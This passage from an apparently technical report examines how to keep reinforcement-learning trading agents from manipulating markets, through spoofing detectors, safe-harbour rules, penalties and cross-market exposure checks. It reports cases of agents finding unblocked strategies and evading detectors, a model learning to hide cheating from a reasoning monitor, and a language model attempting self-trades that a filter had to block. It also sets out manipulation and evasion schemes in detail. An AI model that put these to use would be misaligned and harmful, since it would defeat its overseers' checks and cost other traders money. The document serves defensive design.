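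The proportion of abusive sequences also changes as the agent learns. If the agent spoofs in half its sequences early in training, 99 per cent of the alarms from the 99-per-cent detector are correct. Once it spoofs in only one sequence in 10,000, nearly all the penalties it receives are for honest trading.

The damage from false alarms depends on which traders the detector wrongly flags. A penalty of 60 dollars per alarm outweighs the 50 dollars that the decoys add in the worked example. The market maker that earned 25 dollars from 100 orders and 95 cancellations would produce about ten sequences of 20 messages. If the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, the average penalty is 6 dollars and the market maker can keep quoting. But market makers resemble spoofers more than most traders do. If market makers produce 4 per cent of all honest sequences, the detector could flag a fifth of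 those and still have an overall specificity of 99 per cent. The average penalty would then be 120 dollars, and the agent would learn to stop quoting.

Blocking every flagged sequence is harder to justify because the detector would block 101 honest sequences for each abusive one. If a spoof costs other traders 50 dollars, blocking is worthwhile only if each blocked honest sequence costs its trader less than about 50 cents.

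A second check would help. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, about half of the sequences that failed both checks would be abusive. But detectors that read the same messages tend to make the same mistakes, so checking the news feed or the hedger's contracts would be more useful than adding another neural network.

### Rule 10b-18 as a set of constraints

A designer could allow the agent to do only what a regulator has approved in advance, instead of trying to recognise honest trading case by case. The obvious model is a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which the law protects a trader from some manipulation charges. SEC Rule 10b-18 provides one for companies that buy back their own shares, since these purchases could otherwise look like an attempt to raise the share price.

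The rule, as it stands in the regulations of the SEC (2022), has four conditions, and Jonathan Macey lists the same four in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Want More Public Companies?* (2026). Three of them convert almost directly into code:

$$p \leq \max(B, L), \qquad \sum_k q_k \leq 0.25\,\bar V, \qquad t < T - m.$$

Here $p$ is the price the company pays, $B$ is the highest independent bid and $L$ is the price of the last independent trade. A bid or trade is independent if neither the company nor its affiliates were behind it. The $q_k$ are all the purchases that the company and its affiliates make that day, and $\bar V$ is the average daily volume over the previous four calendar weeks. $T$ is the closing time, and $m$ is 10 minutes for large, actively traded shares and 30 minutes for others. The company also can't make the first purchase of the day. Finally, it must use only one broker or dealer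 per day.

These limits have some exceptions. Once a week, the company may exceed the volume limit with one large block purchase if it buys nothing else that day. It can also buy after the close at or below the closing price, subject to further conditions. After a market-wide trading halt, the volume limit rises to 100 per cent of the average.

A company that breaks one condition loses the protection for all its purchases that day. A single penalty for losing the day's protection would therefore give the agent no reason to follow the conditions after its first breach. A hard constraint on every order works better, together with a rule that stops all buying for the day if a breach still occurs.

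The safe harbour is narrow even for an agent that meets every condition. It covers only purchases of the company's own common stock, so it does not help a market maker or a hedge fund. It protects against charges based solely on the timing, price or volume of the purchases or the number of brokers used, so a company that publishes false news before buying is still liable for that news. It also excludes purchases that technically meet the conditions but are part of a plan to evade the securities laws.

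The conditions also don't prevent a company from raising its share price gradually. Suppose the uninformed buyer in the example from Fox and colleagues were the company itself, with an average volume of 4,000 shares a day. Buying 1,000 shares a day for ten days would satisfy the volume limit. The price limit compares each purchase with the latest independent price, which has already risen in response to the earlier purchases. If enough people were willing to sell at the bid, the company could keep buying as its own purchases raised the price from 10 dollars to 11.

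The volume limit also rises as the company buys, because its ordinary purchases count towards the average. If other people trade 300,000 shares a day, the limit starts at 75,000 and gradually rises to 100,000 as the company's purchases enter the average.

*Accelerated Share Repurchases, Corporate Governance, and Market Integrity* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by law professor Lynn Bai and buyback adviser Michael Seigne, describes a possible real case. In November 2023, General Motors paid four banks 10 billion dollars, about a quarter of its market value, to buy back its shares. The banks borrowed about 215 million shares, delivered them immediately, and spent the next 12 months buying shares to replace them. The company bought another 7 billion dollars of its shares directly, about half of it while the banks were still buying. The average price under the banks' contract was about 41 dollars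 a share, 42 per cent above the price before the announcement.

Bai and Seigne argue that each day's purchases in such a programme may comply with Rule 10b-18 while the total distorts the price. They don't allege improper intent. Their main comparison is with Ford, whose shares did much worse over the same period, but they can't show how much of the difference came from the buying. But they are right that the rule doesn't limit the total. A designer can easily add a limit, for example by capping purchases over a year or requiring a pause between large programmes.

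### The cost to lawful buybacks

Brokers already run algorithms designed for buybacks, or add instructions about Rule 10b-18 to general ones. *Price ceilings, market structure, and payout policies* (Li, Ye and Zheng, 2024) analyses a natural experiment in which the rule's conditions restricted lawful buybacks. In 2016, the SEC increased the minimum price step from 1 cent to 5 cents for 1,200 randomly chosen stocks. Buybacks in those stocks fell by 21 per cent compared with a control group, and by 45 per cent where the bid-ask spread had been below 5 cents.

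Under the price limit, companies can't outbid other traders, so they have to queue at the same price. With wider price steps, the queues became much longer, and high-frequency traders usually reached the front first. Some companies avoided the queues by using dark pools, private markets that don't display orders. But for 400 of the stocks, another rule in the experiment stopped dark pools from filling orders except at a better price than the public one. A company couldn't offer a better price without leaving the safe harbour, so the two rules effectively kept buybacks out of dark pools.

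Companies could have given up the protection and kept buying, because Rule 10b-18 is voluntary. The SEC can't presume that a company has manipulated the market merely because it bought outside the rule's conditions. The SEC had earlier proposed binding limits on buybacks but withdrew them when it adopted the rule. According to Li and colleagues, companies are generally reluctant to buy without the protection. A designer who turns the conditions into hard constraints likewise keeps the agent from buying outside them, but should not treat every purchase outside them as evidence of manipulation.

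Macey argues that the conditions are too strict because they make a company's orders slow and easy to recognise. Faster traders can then buy ahead of the company and sell to it at a higher price. He quotes the head of trading at a large asset manager, who called the buyback "probably the most gameable order in the marketplace". Publishing an agent's constraints can therefore help others manipulate the price against it.

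The safe harbour's conditions may also change for reasons unrelated to manipulation. In January 2026, an executive order directed the SEC's chairman to consider denying the safe harbour to certain defence contractors. Lynn (2026), in *Share Repurchases Back in the Spotlight*, calls such a change unprecedented and notes that the companies could still buy back their shares without the protection.

### The European exemptions

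Article 5 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation exempts share buybacks that meet some similar conditions. The company must publish the details before trading starts, report its trades and keep within limits on price and volume. The buyback's sole purpose must be to reduce the company's capital, supply shares for convertible debt, or supply shares to employees. An agent can check its prices and volumes, but the purpose depends on what the company's managers decided.

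The same article exempts stabilisation, in which banks support the price of newly issued securities for a limited time. The banks have to disclose the trading, notify the regulator and respect a price limit. Because they do intend to hold the price up, an accurate measure of price distortion would flag their trading, even though it is lawful when done openly and within the limits. The agent therefore needs the dates, the maximum price and the firm's confirmation that the disclosures have been made.

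Article 13 contains the defence for accepted market practices, which national regulators establish. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) covered four practices under the current regulation in its 2020 report, in Spain, Portugal, France and Italy. All four concern liquidity contracts. The National Law Review explains that under these contracts, a company pays an investment firm to trade its shares solely to make them easier to buy and sell. A firm that trades for its own profit can't use the defence.

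By June 2021, the Italian and Portuguese practices covered only a marginal number of contracts, according to Mondo Visione's *ESMA Issues 2021 Report On Accepted Market Practices Under MAR* (2022). The French practice appears to have remained in use, since the trade association AMAFI (2024) reissued its guidance on these contracts in September 2024. A designer would need to check with each national regulator before relying on any of the four practices.

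ESMA does not support every such practice. It supported the Spanish one in 2019, but ESMA (2021) concluded that a revised French version was incompatible with the regulation. The French version did not limit the investment firm's position, and its limits on volume and resources were much higher than ESMA recommended. Without a position limit, a firm could keep buying a falling share and support its price while claiming to provide liquidity. ESMA's opinion was not binding, and the French regulator went ahead in July 2021 and published its reasons in AMF's *Liquidity contracts*. A national regulator can therefore approve conduct that ESMA considers incompatible with European law.

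### Allowing only listed conduct or banning only listed conduct

An agent with a permission list may do only what is on the list, while an agent with a prohibition list may do anything that is not on it. For example, a permission list might contain only Rule 10b-18 buybacks, and a prohibition list might contain the patterns from the JPMorgan, Shinhan and Athena cases.

| Conduct | Permission list | Prohibition list |
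|---|---|---|
| Posting decoys and cancelling them after four seconds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Posting decoys and cancelling them after six seconds | Blocked | Allowed |
| Ordinary market making | Blocked | Partly blocked |
| Hedging in the closing auction | Blocked | Allowed, within the cap |
| Raising the price through a year of buybacks | Allowed | Allowed |

The permission list is safer against strategies that nobody anticipated, which matters because training is a search for profitable strategies. But it blocks most lawful trading. The designer could add market making and hedging to the list, but defining them would require the same facts about news, willingness to trade and outside contracts that the agent's order log lacks.

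Byrd's restricted learner, which could only buy, sell or wait, earned about a fifth less than the hand-written honest policy, which gives some idea of what such a restriction costs. An agent limited to a list of permitted actions like this one can still combine them harmfully, since a pump and dump requires only purchases and sales.

An agent may also keep to a permission list while its reward gives it a purpose the exemption doesn't cover. Suppose a company trains one buyback agent to pay as little as possible and another to raise the share price by the end of the quarter. Both could meet all four conditions of the Rule 10b-18 safe harbour every day. The first would buy when many shares were on offer, and the second when few were, because each purchase would then move the price furthest. Even though the second agent's orders comply, its reward function is direct evidence of a scheme that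 the safe harbour excludes. The designer should therefore check that the reward matches the regulator's purpose in granting the exemption before relying on a permission list.

Permission lists work best for an agent with one narrow task, such as executing a buyback at the lowest cost. A market maker needs more freedom, so a short list of precise bans and a penalty for suspicious sequences of orders will probably suit it better. A firm that does both kinds of trading could use a separate agent for each, but it would have to check their orders together.

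## Checking what the agent does once a strategy is penalised

An agent that stops posting decoy orders may still be manipulating the market. Retraining replaces the penalised strategy with whatever now earns the most reward, which may be another form of manipulation that the specification does not cover.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called such a replacement the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates it with a system whose goal is to make people happy. The system plans to give them heroin, so its programmers penalise that. It switches to cocaine, and once they penalise every drug on the list of banned substances, it looks for a new drug.

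The same thing can happen to the agent in the worked example. Suppose it can choose among five strategies, and its developer adds one ban at a time. The first ban covers decoy orders that the agent cancels within five seconds, the second extends the limit to a minute, and the third covers buying heavily and then selling into the rally.

| Strategy | Daily profit in dollars | Detected after ban 1 | Detected after ban 2 | Detected after ban 3 |
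|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys cancelled within five seconds | 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decoys cancelled after six seconds | 37 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heavy buying to start a rally, then selling | 22 | No | No | Yes |
| Test orders that reveal a hidden buyer | 12 | No | No | No |
| Honest trading | 4 | No | No | No |

If $B_n$ is the set of strategies that the specification detects after $n$ bans, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected profit, a heavy enough penalty leads the agent to

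$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi \notin B_n} J(\pi).$$

With each round of retraining, the agent's profit falls, from 40 dollars to 37, then 22, then 12. The agent is still manipulating the market after each round, although the lower profits and lack of alerts look like progress to the developer. It will trade honestly only when the specification detects every manipulative strategy that earns more than the 4 dollars available from honest trading. The list of bans therefore doesn't have to include a strategy that earns 3 dollars, because the agent earns more by trading honestly.

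Arbital gives three conditions under which the problem is likely to recur. The system searches for whatever achieves its goal, there are too many similar strategies for anyone to check them all, and the designers can't define exactly what they want. A trading agent meets all three. Byrd's detector describes each message by only two yes-or-no features, but 20 messages can still form $4^{20}$, or about 1.1 trillion, different sequences.

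Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that people were unlikely to build a system that maximises something minus an ad hoc penalty, because the approach "looks totally doomed". He was discussing much more advanced systems, but a trading agent that maximises profit minus a penalty for spoofing has the same design.

### Close relatives of spoofing

The European Union describes several practices that an agent might switch to after a ban on spoofing. A detector trained only on spoofing could miss each for a different reason.

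| Practice | What the trader does | Why a spoofing detector may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Pinging | Sends small orders to find out whether hidden orders exist | The orders are too small to make the book look lopsided |
| Momentum ignition | Starts or strengthens a trend so that others join in, then trades at the better price | The orders may be real trades, with nothing to cancel |
| Quote stuffing | Sends huge numbers of orders, changes or cancellations to slow other traders down or hide its own strategy | The messages need not favour one side of the book |
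| Smoking | Posts attractive orders, then quickly worsens their terms before slower traders arrive | The trader does want to trade, but at the worse price |

The law is clearer on some of these strategies than on others. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues treat pinging as legally different from spoofing and describe it as controversial. A developer may therefore have to decide whether to penalise conduct that a court might allow.

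The hardest cases are real orders that the agent places mainly for their effect on other traders, because they can look the same as a fund's ordinary purchases. (An agent could also move its manipulation to another market or into published statements, where a check on one order book would not find it.)

Bans with a fixed time limit may also be narrower than the law. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), which amend the EU's descriptions of manipulation, allow authorities to assess the indicators over periods longer or shorter than a trading day, particularly for algorithmic trading. They also cover price changes that only partly reverse. An agent that waited six seconds would avoid a developer's five-second ban, but not the scrutiny of a regulator who chose a longer period.

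### Searches that avoid the detector

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured how much a manipulative strategy loses by avoiding detection. They built a simulated market in which prices react to visible orders, and wrote rules that flag spoofing, layering and self-trading. They then used a search program to look for order schedules that gained the most from the price reaction without being flagged.

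Gains are measured in tick-lots, where one tick-lot is the smallest possible price step on one standard unit of the asset. With a strong price reaction, a simple spoofing schedule gained 12.06 tick-lots per session and raised an alert in all 100 test sessions. The schedule that the search found gained 9.78, about 81 per cent as much, and raised no alerts. With the price reaction fitted to Nasdaq data for Intel and Microsoft, the schedule from the search kept just under half of the gain, again without alerts.

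Every schedule lost money overall because of the bid-ask spread, and the gains from the price reaction only reduced the loss. An agent that could stay out of the market would not use these schedules, but one that had to trade anyway might.

The schedules also avoided alerts less reliably than the first results suggest. On real price paths, which move more sharply, they raised alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 sessions. A new search on real paths found schedules that raised alerts in only three or four, but under the strong price reaction these lost about 70 per cent of the gain.

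General-purpose models can respond to a detector in a similar way. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a model penalised for signs of cheating in its written reasoning could learn to hide the signs and keep cheating.

### Two readings of Byrd's results

Byrd's guided agents had low detector scores but still earned roughly forty times as much as the honest policy. Traders that read the order book lost about $84,000 to $86,000 a day when trading alongside the guided agents, compared with about $1,700 alongside the honest policy.

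Those losses appear to be averages per trader. If nine of the ten book-reading traders each lost the amount in Byrd's table, and the fastest one had the separate result that Byrd gives for it, the gains and losses in each market add up to almost zero. On that assumption, the daily totals in dollars are:

| | Honest policy | Guided by reduced reward | Unconstrained learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 517 | 19,987 | 61,764 |
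| Nine slower book-reading traders | −14,886 | −775,170 | −6,809,283 |
| Fastest book-reading trader | 1,985 | −10,882 | −214,718 |
| The other 1,000 traders | 12,500 | 765,500 | 6,961,500 |

The guided agent kept less than 3 per cent of what the book-reading traders lost. Nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 ordinary traders, presumably because the book-reading traders could no longer exploit them. An agent's own profit can therefore greatly understate its effect on others.

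The guided agents may have earned their remaining profit lawfully. Unlike the restricted learner, they could post buy orders below the market and wait for a better price, and Byrd expected this flexibility to raise their profits. Large but sincere buy orders could also mislead traders who rely on the order book, so those traders' losses do not prove that the agent was manipulating them.

The second interpretation is that the agents found manipulation that the detector does not recognise. Occasional ordinary spoofing probably doesn't explain the profit. An agent that behaved like the unconstrained learner about 10 per cent of the time and like the restricted learner otherwise would have scored about the same on the detector as the reward-guided agent, but earned roughly 6,300 dollars a day, less than a third as much. This estimate is crude because a small number of messages could produce much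 of the profit.

The size of the other traders' losses makes the second interpretation somewhat more plausible, but Byrd did not run an experiment that could decide between the two. A researcher could do so by stopping the guided agent from learning and running it twice in the same simulated market, with the same random events. In the second run, its unfilled orders would be hidden from the other traders but could still trade. If the profit came from buying at better prices, most of it should remain. If the profit fell to a few hundred dollars, the agent had depended on other traders' reactions to orders that had not traded.

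Wang and Wellman ran a similar comparison with a hand-written spoofer in *Market Manipulation* (2020). The spoofer's average payoff was 411 with its manipulative orders and 324 without them, so those orders produced about a fifth of the payoff.

A fall in profit would still not prove manipulation, because honest traders also benefit when others react to their orders. In one of the markets that Nandi and colleagues simulated, a patient market maker gained 10.7 tick-lots from the price reaction, about twice the gain from the best schedule that any search found. The developer would also have to check whether the agent expected to be better off if its unfilled orders traded.

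### A procedure for checking the retrained agent

A developer should keep some kinds of manipulation out of the detector's training data and use them to test it. With simulated examples of spoofing, momentum ignition, quote stuffing and pinging, the developer could train four detectors, leaving out a different practice each time. If the detector trained without momentum ignition fails to recognise it, the final detector will probably miss other practices that nobody thought to include. Byrd's test with a second spoofing policy was easier, because that policy followed the same basic scheme as the first. Once the developer has used a failed test to improve the detector, the developer needs a new practice for the next test.

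The second check is a measure of harm that is not part of the reward. The developer can run the market once with the trained agent and once with an honest agent, and compare the other traders' losses. Byrd's guided agents would pass a check based on the detector's score but fail this one, because the slower book-reading traders lost about fifty times as much beside them as beside the honest policy. Some harm is normal. In Wang and Wellman's market, even an honest market maker moved prices 15 per cent as much as the original spoofer. A large loss to other traders is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of manipulation. If the developer adds this measure to the penalty, the agent will learn to keep it low, and the developer will need another independent measure.

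The developer should also compare the agent's profit with that of an honest reference. A hand-written policy may trade poorly, which would make any competent agent look suspicious. A better reference is a second learner with the same information and actions, trained in a market where the other traders can't see its unfilled orders. If this learner earned 20,000 dollars a day in Byrd's market, the lawful interpretation of the guided agents' profit would be much more convincing, but if it earned 500, their profit would need another explanation.

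After each new ban, the developer has to retrain the agent and repeat all these checks. One training run isn't enough, because the agent may miss a strategy that a longer search would find. When Nandi and colleagues tripled their search budget, the best gain they found without alerts or order limits in the Microsoft-based market rose from 2.84 to 5.03 tick-lots. The developer should therefore train several test agents from different random starting points, each for longer than the agent that will trade.

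The number of alerts can be misleading. Suppose a filter limits the agent's displayed orders to twice the normal size of the queue, and the detector raises an alert at three times that size. The detector can then never raise an alert, even if the agent is trying to manipulate the market. Nandi and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, as a market maker. It traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions without a filter and in none with one, but the filter had to reject 16 orders that attempted it. The developer should count rejected orders as well as alerts, since an agent that keeps attempting a banned trade has not learned to avoid it.

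### Could several detectors or fewer actions close the gap?

A penalised strategy may have few enough profitable variants to work through all of them in practice. Wang and Wellman let a spoofer adapt to a detector, retrained the detector on the new behaviour, and repeated this for three rounds. In each round, the adapted spoofer almost completely escaped the previous detector, but the retrained detector caught it.

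| Version of the spoofer | Payoff | Effect on prices, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 411 | 1.00 |
| After round 1 | 362 | 0.50 |
| After round 2 | 310 | 0.30 |
| After round 3 | 303 | 0.22 |
| Same trades without manipulative orders | 324 | 0 |

From the second round onwards, the spoofer earned no more than it would have without manipulation. This is encouraging, but Wang and Wellman caution that cleverer adaptation might keep more of the effect.

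Byrd recommends using several detectors together, and Nandi and colleagues found some support for that. Their rules missed all 2,400 sessions with the evasive schedules, a detector based on the order-to-trade ratio caught 76 per cent, and a trained detector caught every one. When the search had to avoid all three, every schedule it tried raised at least one alert. However, they had trained the trained detector on schedules of the same general type, so it may do much worse against other types. The combination also raised false alerts in 23 of 100 sessions of a large, honest market maker, compared with 15 for the trained detector alone.

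The alternative is to give the agent fewer actions. Arbital recommends a list of what is permitted over a growing list of bans. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) write in *The Agentic Regulator* that the learner in Byrd's study could discover spoofing as long as it could place and cancel limit orders. The restricted learner lacked that ability.

But removing limit orders doesn't prevent every kind of manipulation. The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained could only choose how much to buy or sell, and it still learned to profit from its own effect on the price. A developer could rule out that strategy by forbidding sales, but only if the agent's whole task is to buy. A market maker has to buy, sell and place limit orders, so its developer has to repeat the checks for as long as the agent keeps learning.

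## Manipulation that spans venues, instruments and benchmarks

A developer who runs all these checks on one order book can still miss an agent that loses money there and makes it back elsewhere. The agent overpays for some shares, which raises their price and makes another contract the firm holds more valuable. It can do this without decoy orders or cancellations.

That other contract often depends on a benchmark, a published price or rate, computed from trades or quotes, that settles other contracts. A common type is the volume-weighted average price,

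$$\beta = \frac{\sum_k q_k P_k}{\sum_k q_k},$$

where trade $k$ is for $q_k$ shares at price $P_k$. Suppose that $V$ shares trade while the benchmark is being set, and that the agent pays $x$ dollars too much for $q$ of them. If nobody else's price changes, this costs the agent $qx$ and raises the benchmark by $qx/V$. A firm whose contracts pay the benchmark price on $h$ shares then makes

$$qx\left(\frac{h}{V} - 1\right).$$

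The scheme is profitable whenever $h$ is larger than $V$, however small the overpayment. This condition is realistic because, according to Zhang (2019), the contracts settled on a benchmark often far exceed the trades used to calculate it.

For example, suppose $h$ is 500,000 shares and $V$ is 200,000. Paying 10 cents too much per share for 20,000 shares costs an extra 2,000 dollars, raises the benchmark by one cent and earns 5,000 dollars on the contracts. If the benchmark counts trades on only one exchange, the agent can buy there and immediately sell the shares on another.

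The measures in the previous sections hardly affect this scheme. It involves no cancelled orders to charge for, and the artificial profit on the shares is negative, so a penalty on that profit would be zero. An impact penalty equal to the overpayment would raise the cost to 4,000 dollars, which is still less than the gain.

### A simulated benchmark

*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) simulates a scheme of this kind. Ten ordinary traders and one manipulator trade a single security through an order book for 10,000 time steps. Each trader arrives at random times, about 50 times on average. On each arrival, it withdraws any unfilled order and offers to buy or sell one unit. The security's underlying value fluctuates around 100,000. Traders observe this value imprecisely, and each also has private reasons for wanting more or fewer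 units. They ask for a random profit margin of up to 1,000, but accept the best visible order if it gives them enough of that margin.

The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price of every trade in the session. Shearer and colleagues chose this formula because Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, had found it fairly robust. Under this formula, splitting an order into a hundred small trades doesn't increase its weight, as it would if every trade counted equally.

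The manipulator's total payoff is

$$U = U_{\text{market}} + \psi\beta,$$

where $U_{\text{market}}$ is its gain or loss from trading and $\psi$ is its outside holding, either 40 or −40. With a holding of 40, each one-point rise in the benchmark is worth 40 to the manipulator. It can hold at most 10 units of the security itself.

The manipulator sets its prices like an ordinary trader, then shifts them all by a fixed amount in the direction that helps its outside holding. The shift could be 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. Shearer and colleagues looked for equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching strategy. They tested manipulation in both directions in three markets with different levels of volatility and noise, and ran at least 50,000 simulations for each combination of strategies. In every market, they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator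 chose a shift of 2,500, or 2.5 per cent of the average underlying value.

Compared with the same markets without manipulation, the results were:

| Group | Effect of the manipulation |
|---|---|
| Manipulator, trading only | Loses |
| Manipulator, including its outside holding | Gains |
| Ten ordinary traders | Gain, because the manipulator gives them better prices |
| All eleven traders, trading only | Lose, because some units go to traders who value them less |
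| Outsiders with the opposite benchmark holding | Lose |

The simulation doesn't include the outsiders. Their loss follows from assuming that whatever the manipulator gains on a benchmark contract, someone else loses.

The ordinary traders have no reason to avoid the manipulator or report it. The independent check in the previous section compared other traders' losses alongside the trained agent with their losses alongside an honest one. Here that check would make the manipulator look helpful, because the people it harms are not in the market the developer is measuring.

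The manipulator in the 2019 workshop paper follows a hand-written rule, so the experiment shows that manipulation can be profitable but not that an agent would discover it. Shearer and Rauterberg added strategies produced by deep reinforcement learning in a 2022 working paper, which became a conference paper in 2023. The manipulator again lost money on its trades but gained a larger amount through the benchmark.

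The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The ordinary traders in the 2019 version could adjust only how readily they accepted a visible price, and the hand-written manipulator ignored the state of the order book. Shearer and colleagues also note that many real benchmarks use more complicated formulas, which could be easier or harder to move. More recent work has not filled this gap, and the learner that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained in 2026 traded a single asset and had no outside holding that could benefit from its trades.

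### Leaving outside holdings out of the reward

The simplest remedy is to reward the agent only for $U_{\text{market}}$. Moving the benchmark then loses money, so the agent has no reason to learn it. The designer doesn't have to estimate an artificial price or define a suspicious pattern. The agent could still learn to spoof, since that is profitable within one market. The designer therefore still needs the other measures.

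Limiting an agent's reward to one instrument makes the firm's hedging worse. Suppose the firm has sold options that cost it 10,000 dollars for every point the index rises. It can remove that risk by holding shares that gain 10,000 dollars a point. But if the agent's reward covers only the shares, it includes their risk and leaves out the options risk they offset, so a penalty on inventory would teach the agent to sell them.

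The firm could instead have a separate person or program calculate the hedge and give the agent a target, such as buying 100,000 shares by the close. This works if that person or program does not benefit from moving the price. But a program rewarded for the firm's total profit can learn to request large purchases just before the benchmark is set, and the trading agent would carry them out without any information about the options.

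A risk limit can have a similar effect. Suppose the firm switches the agent off for the rest of the day once the firm's total losses reach a million dollars. The agent earns nothing while it is off, so it has a reason to move the index in whichever direction keeps the firm's losses below the limit, even though its reward doesn't include the options.

Two agents can also recreate the connection without any shared reward. If the share agent tends to buy heavily at 3.25, an options agent can learn to buy call options at 3.20. This may just be a good forecast. But if the developer trains many pairs of agents and keeps the pair that earns the firm the most, this will favour share agents whose trades help the options agent. Developers should therefore also select share agents on their own profit.

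A less drastic remedy keeps the outside holding in the reward but values it at the benchmark that would have been published without the agent's influence, $\beta^b$:

$$r' = U_{\text{market}} + \psi\beta^b.$$

The agent is then rewarded for hedging against movements in the rest of the market but gains nothing from movements it causes. This applies the earlier split between ordinary and artificial profit to a second market, and it has the same weakness. With a holding equivalent to 500,000 shares, a one-cent error in $\beta^b$ changes the reward by 5,000 dollars.

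### Jane Street and the Bank Nifty index

On 3 July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street, an American trading firm, of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. Jane Street allegedly bought the banks' shares and futures, which raised the index, then sold them while keeping index options that would gain if the index fell (Tiwari, 2025, *Sebi refuses more data to US trading firm Jane Street*). SEBI put the unlawful gains at 48.43 billion rupees, more than half a billion dollars, and barred four of the firm's companies from trading.

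SEBI's figures for the firm's trading between January 2023 and March 2025 appear in The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026):

| Market | Profit or loss, billion rupees |
|---|---|
| Index options | +443.58 |
| Stock futures | −72.08 |
| Index futures | −1.91 |
| Shares | −2.88 |
| Total | +366.71 |

A reward or a check that covered only the shares would have recorded a loss. The table includes all the firm's trading in these markets, and SEBI did not count most of it toward unlawful gains. The pattern in the table doesn't prove manipulation, because an honest hedger also tends to lose in one market when it gains in another.

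Jane Street says it was doing ordinary index arbitrage, which means buying an index where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. If options imply a higher index than the share prices do, an arbitrageur buys the shares and uses options to bet on a fall. These are the same trades as in the first half of SEBI's account.

The difference should appear in the sizes of the two positions. If an arbitrageur's shares gain $10,000 for each point the index rises and its options lose $10,000, it has no reason to push the index either way. If its options lose $50,000 a point instead, it gains a net $40,000 for each point the index falls. It also has a one-sided bet if it sells the shares early and keeps the options, as SEBI alleges.

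Jane Street's lawyers also said that bank shares sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the firm's trades, Tiwari reports in *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*. The trades could still have affected prices, because a share that fell while Jane Street was buying might otherwise have fallen further. But if shares often moved against its trades, that would weaken the claim that the firm could move the index reliably.

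According to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*, Jane Street also relies on two reviews from late 2024, one by India's National Stock Exchange and one by SEBI's surveillance department. Both reportedly found no evidence that its trades had moved the index to benefit its options. The firm says they covered 16 and 17 of the 27 months in SEBI's order. Its lawyers believe SEBI investigated again because a hedge fund in the United Arab Emirates had complained.

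One dispute concerns what a designer could have written down in advance. In February 2025, the exchange cautioned Jane Street about its positions. Tiwari's *Jane Street to SAT* reports that, according to the firm's lawyers, it stopped trading for a few weeks and resumed after SEBI failed to explain what counted as a "large" position. An internal SEBI report had mentioned a limit of about 5 billion rupees on the options' delta, the value of the shares that would gain or lose as much as the options. A firm could easily have coded that limit as a hard constraint if it had known about it.

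SEBI lifted the trading ban on 18 July 2025, after Jane Street had placed the disputed amount in escrow. In September, the regulator told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that it had not yet issued formal charges and might widen the investigation. It still described the case as under investigation in October 2026. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* reports that on 21 October the tribunal reserved its decision on Jane Street's request for more documents, after receiving written arguments from both sides. No court or tribunal has yet decided whether the firm manipulated the index.

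### Measuring exposure across the firm

The arbitrage example suggests what to add to the specification. For each benchmark $j$, the designer needs the number of dollars that the whole firm gains when it rises by one point:

$$H_j = \sum_a \sum_i n_{a,i}\,s_{i,j}.$$

Here $n_{a,i}$ is the number of contracts of type $i$ in account $a$, negative if the firm has sold them, and $s_{i,j}$ is the gain on one such contract when the benchmark rises by a point. If the designer expects the agent's trades to move the benchmark by $\Delta B_j$, the gain they bring to the firm's other positions is

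$$G = \sum_j H_j\,\Delta B_j.$$

An agent whose reward $r$ is the whole firm's profit can then be trained on $r' = r - \lambda\max(0, G)$.

Suppose a bank's shares make up 5 per cent of an index that stands at 50,000 points. Just before the close, the agent buys 100,000 of the shares at an average of 100.10 dollars, as the price rises steadily from 100.00 to 100.20. The next morning the price is back at 100.00, and the agent sells all the shares at that price, losing 10,000 dollars.

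The share price rose by 0.2 per cent, so the index closed 5 points, or 0.01 per cent, higher. The firm has options that settle at that close. Those in one account gain 14,000 dollars for each point the index rises, and those in another lose 4,000, so $H$ is 10,000 dollars a point and the options gain 50,000 dollars in total.

| Records included | Result in dollars |
|---|---|
| Shares only | −10,000 |
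| Shares and the first options account | +60,000 |
| Shares and both options accounts | +40,000 |

This scheme is unprofitable if $\lambda$ is above 0.8, because the penalty then exceeds the 40,000 dollars the agent would otherwise make. With $\lambda = 1$, its reward is −10,000 dollars, the same as if the firm had no options.

The designer has to recalculate $H$ as prices change, especially on the day options expire. An option to buy the index at 50,000 points pays nothing if the index closes at 49,999, but pays a fixed amount for every point above 50,000. A firm can therefore appear to have no exposure just before a small rise makes its options valuable.

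The specification also needs the times at which each benchmark is set and the volume that usually trades then, because the same purchase moves the benchmark further when few others are trading. The ratio $h/V$ from the first example can serve as a simple warning, since the firm can profit by overpaying when it is above one, even if no other trader reacts. The designer could cap the agent's share of trading when benchmarks are set, as in the ban on marking the close, and lower the cap as $H$ grows.

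A cap that applies only to the last few minutes would encourage the agent to start earlier. SEBI accuses Jane Street of "extended marking the close", and the firm's lawyers object that the regulator can't choose the relevant period afterwards. A designer can avoid that argument by applying the penalty on $G$ all day and assuming that trades made long before the close affect the benchmark less.

The formula can still raise false alarms, since it would produce the same 50,000-dollar penalty if a client had told the firm to buy the same 100,000 shares at the same time. The client's instruction explains the purchase but not necessarily its timing, so someone outside the options desk should decide when to place the order. The firm could also hedge its options before buying, which would bring $H$ close to zero and largely remove the penalty and the incentive to manipulate the price.

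### Data that no single firm has

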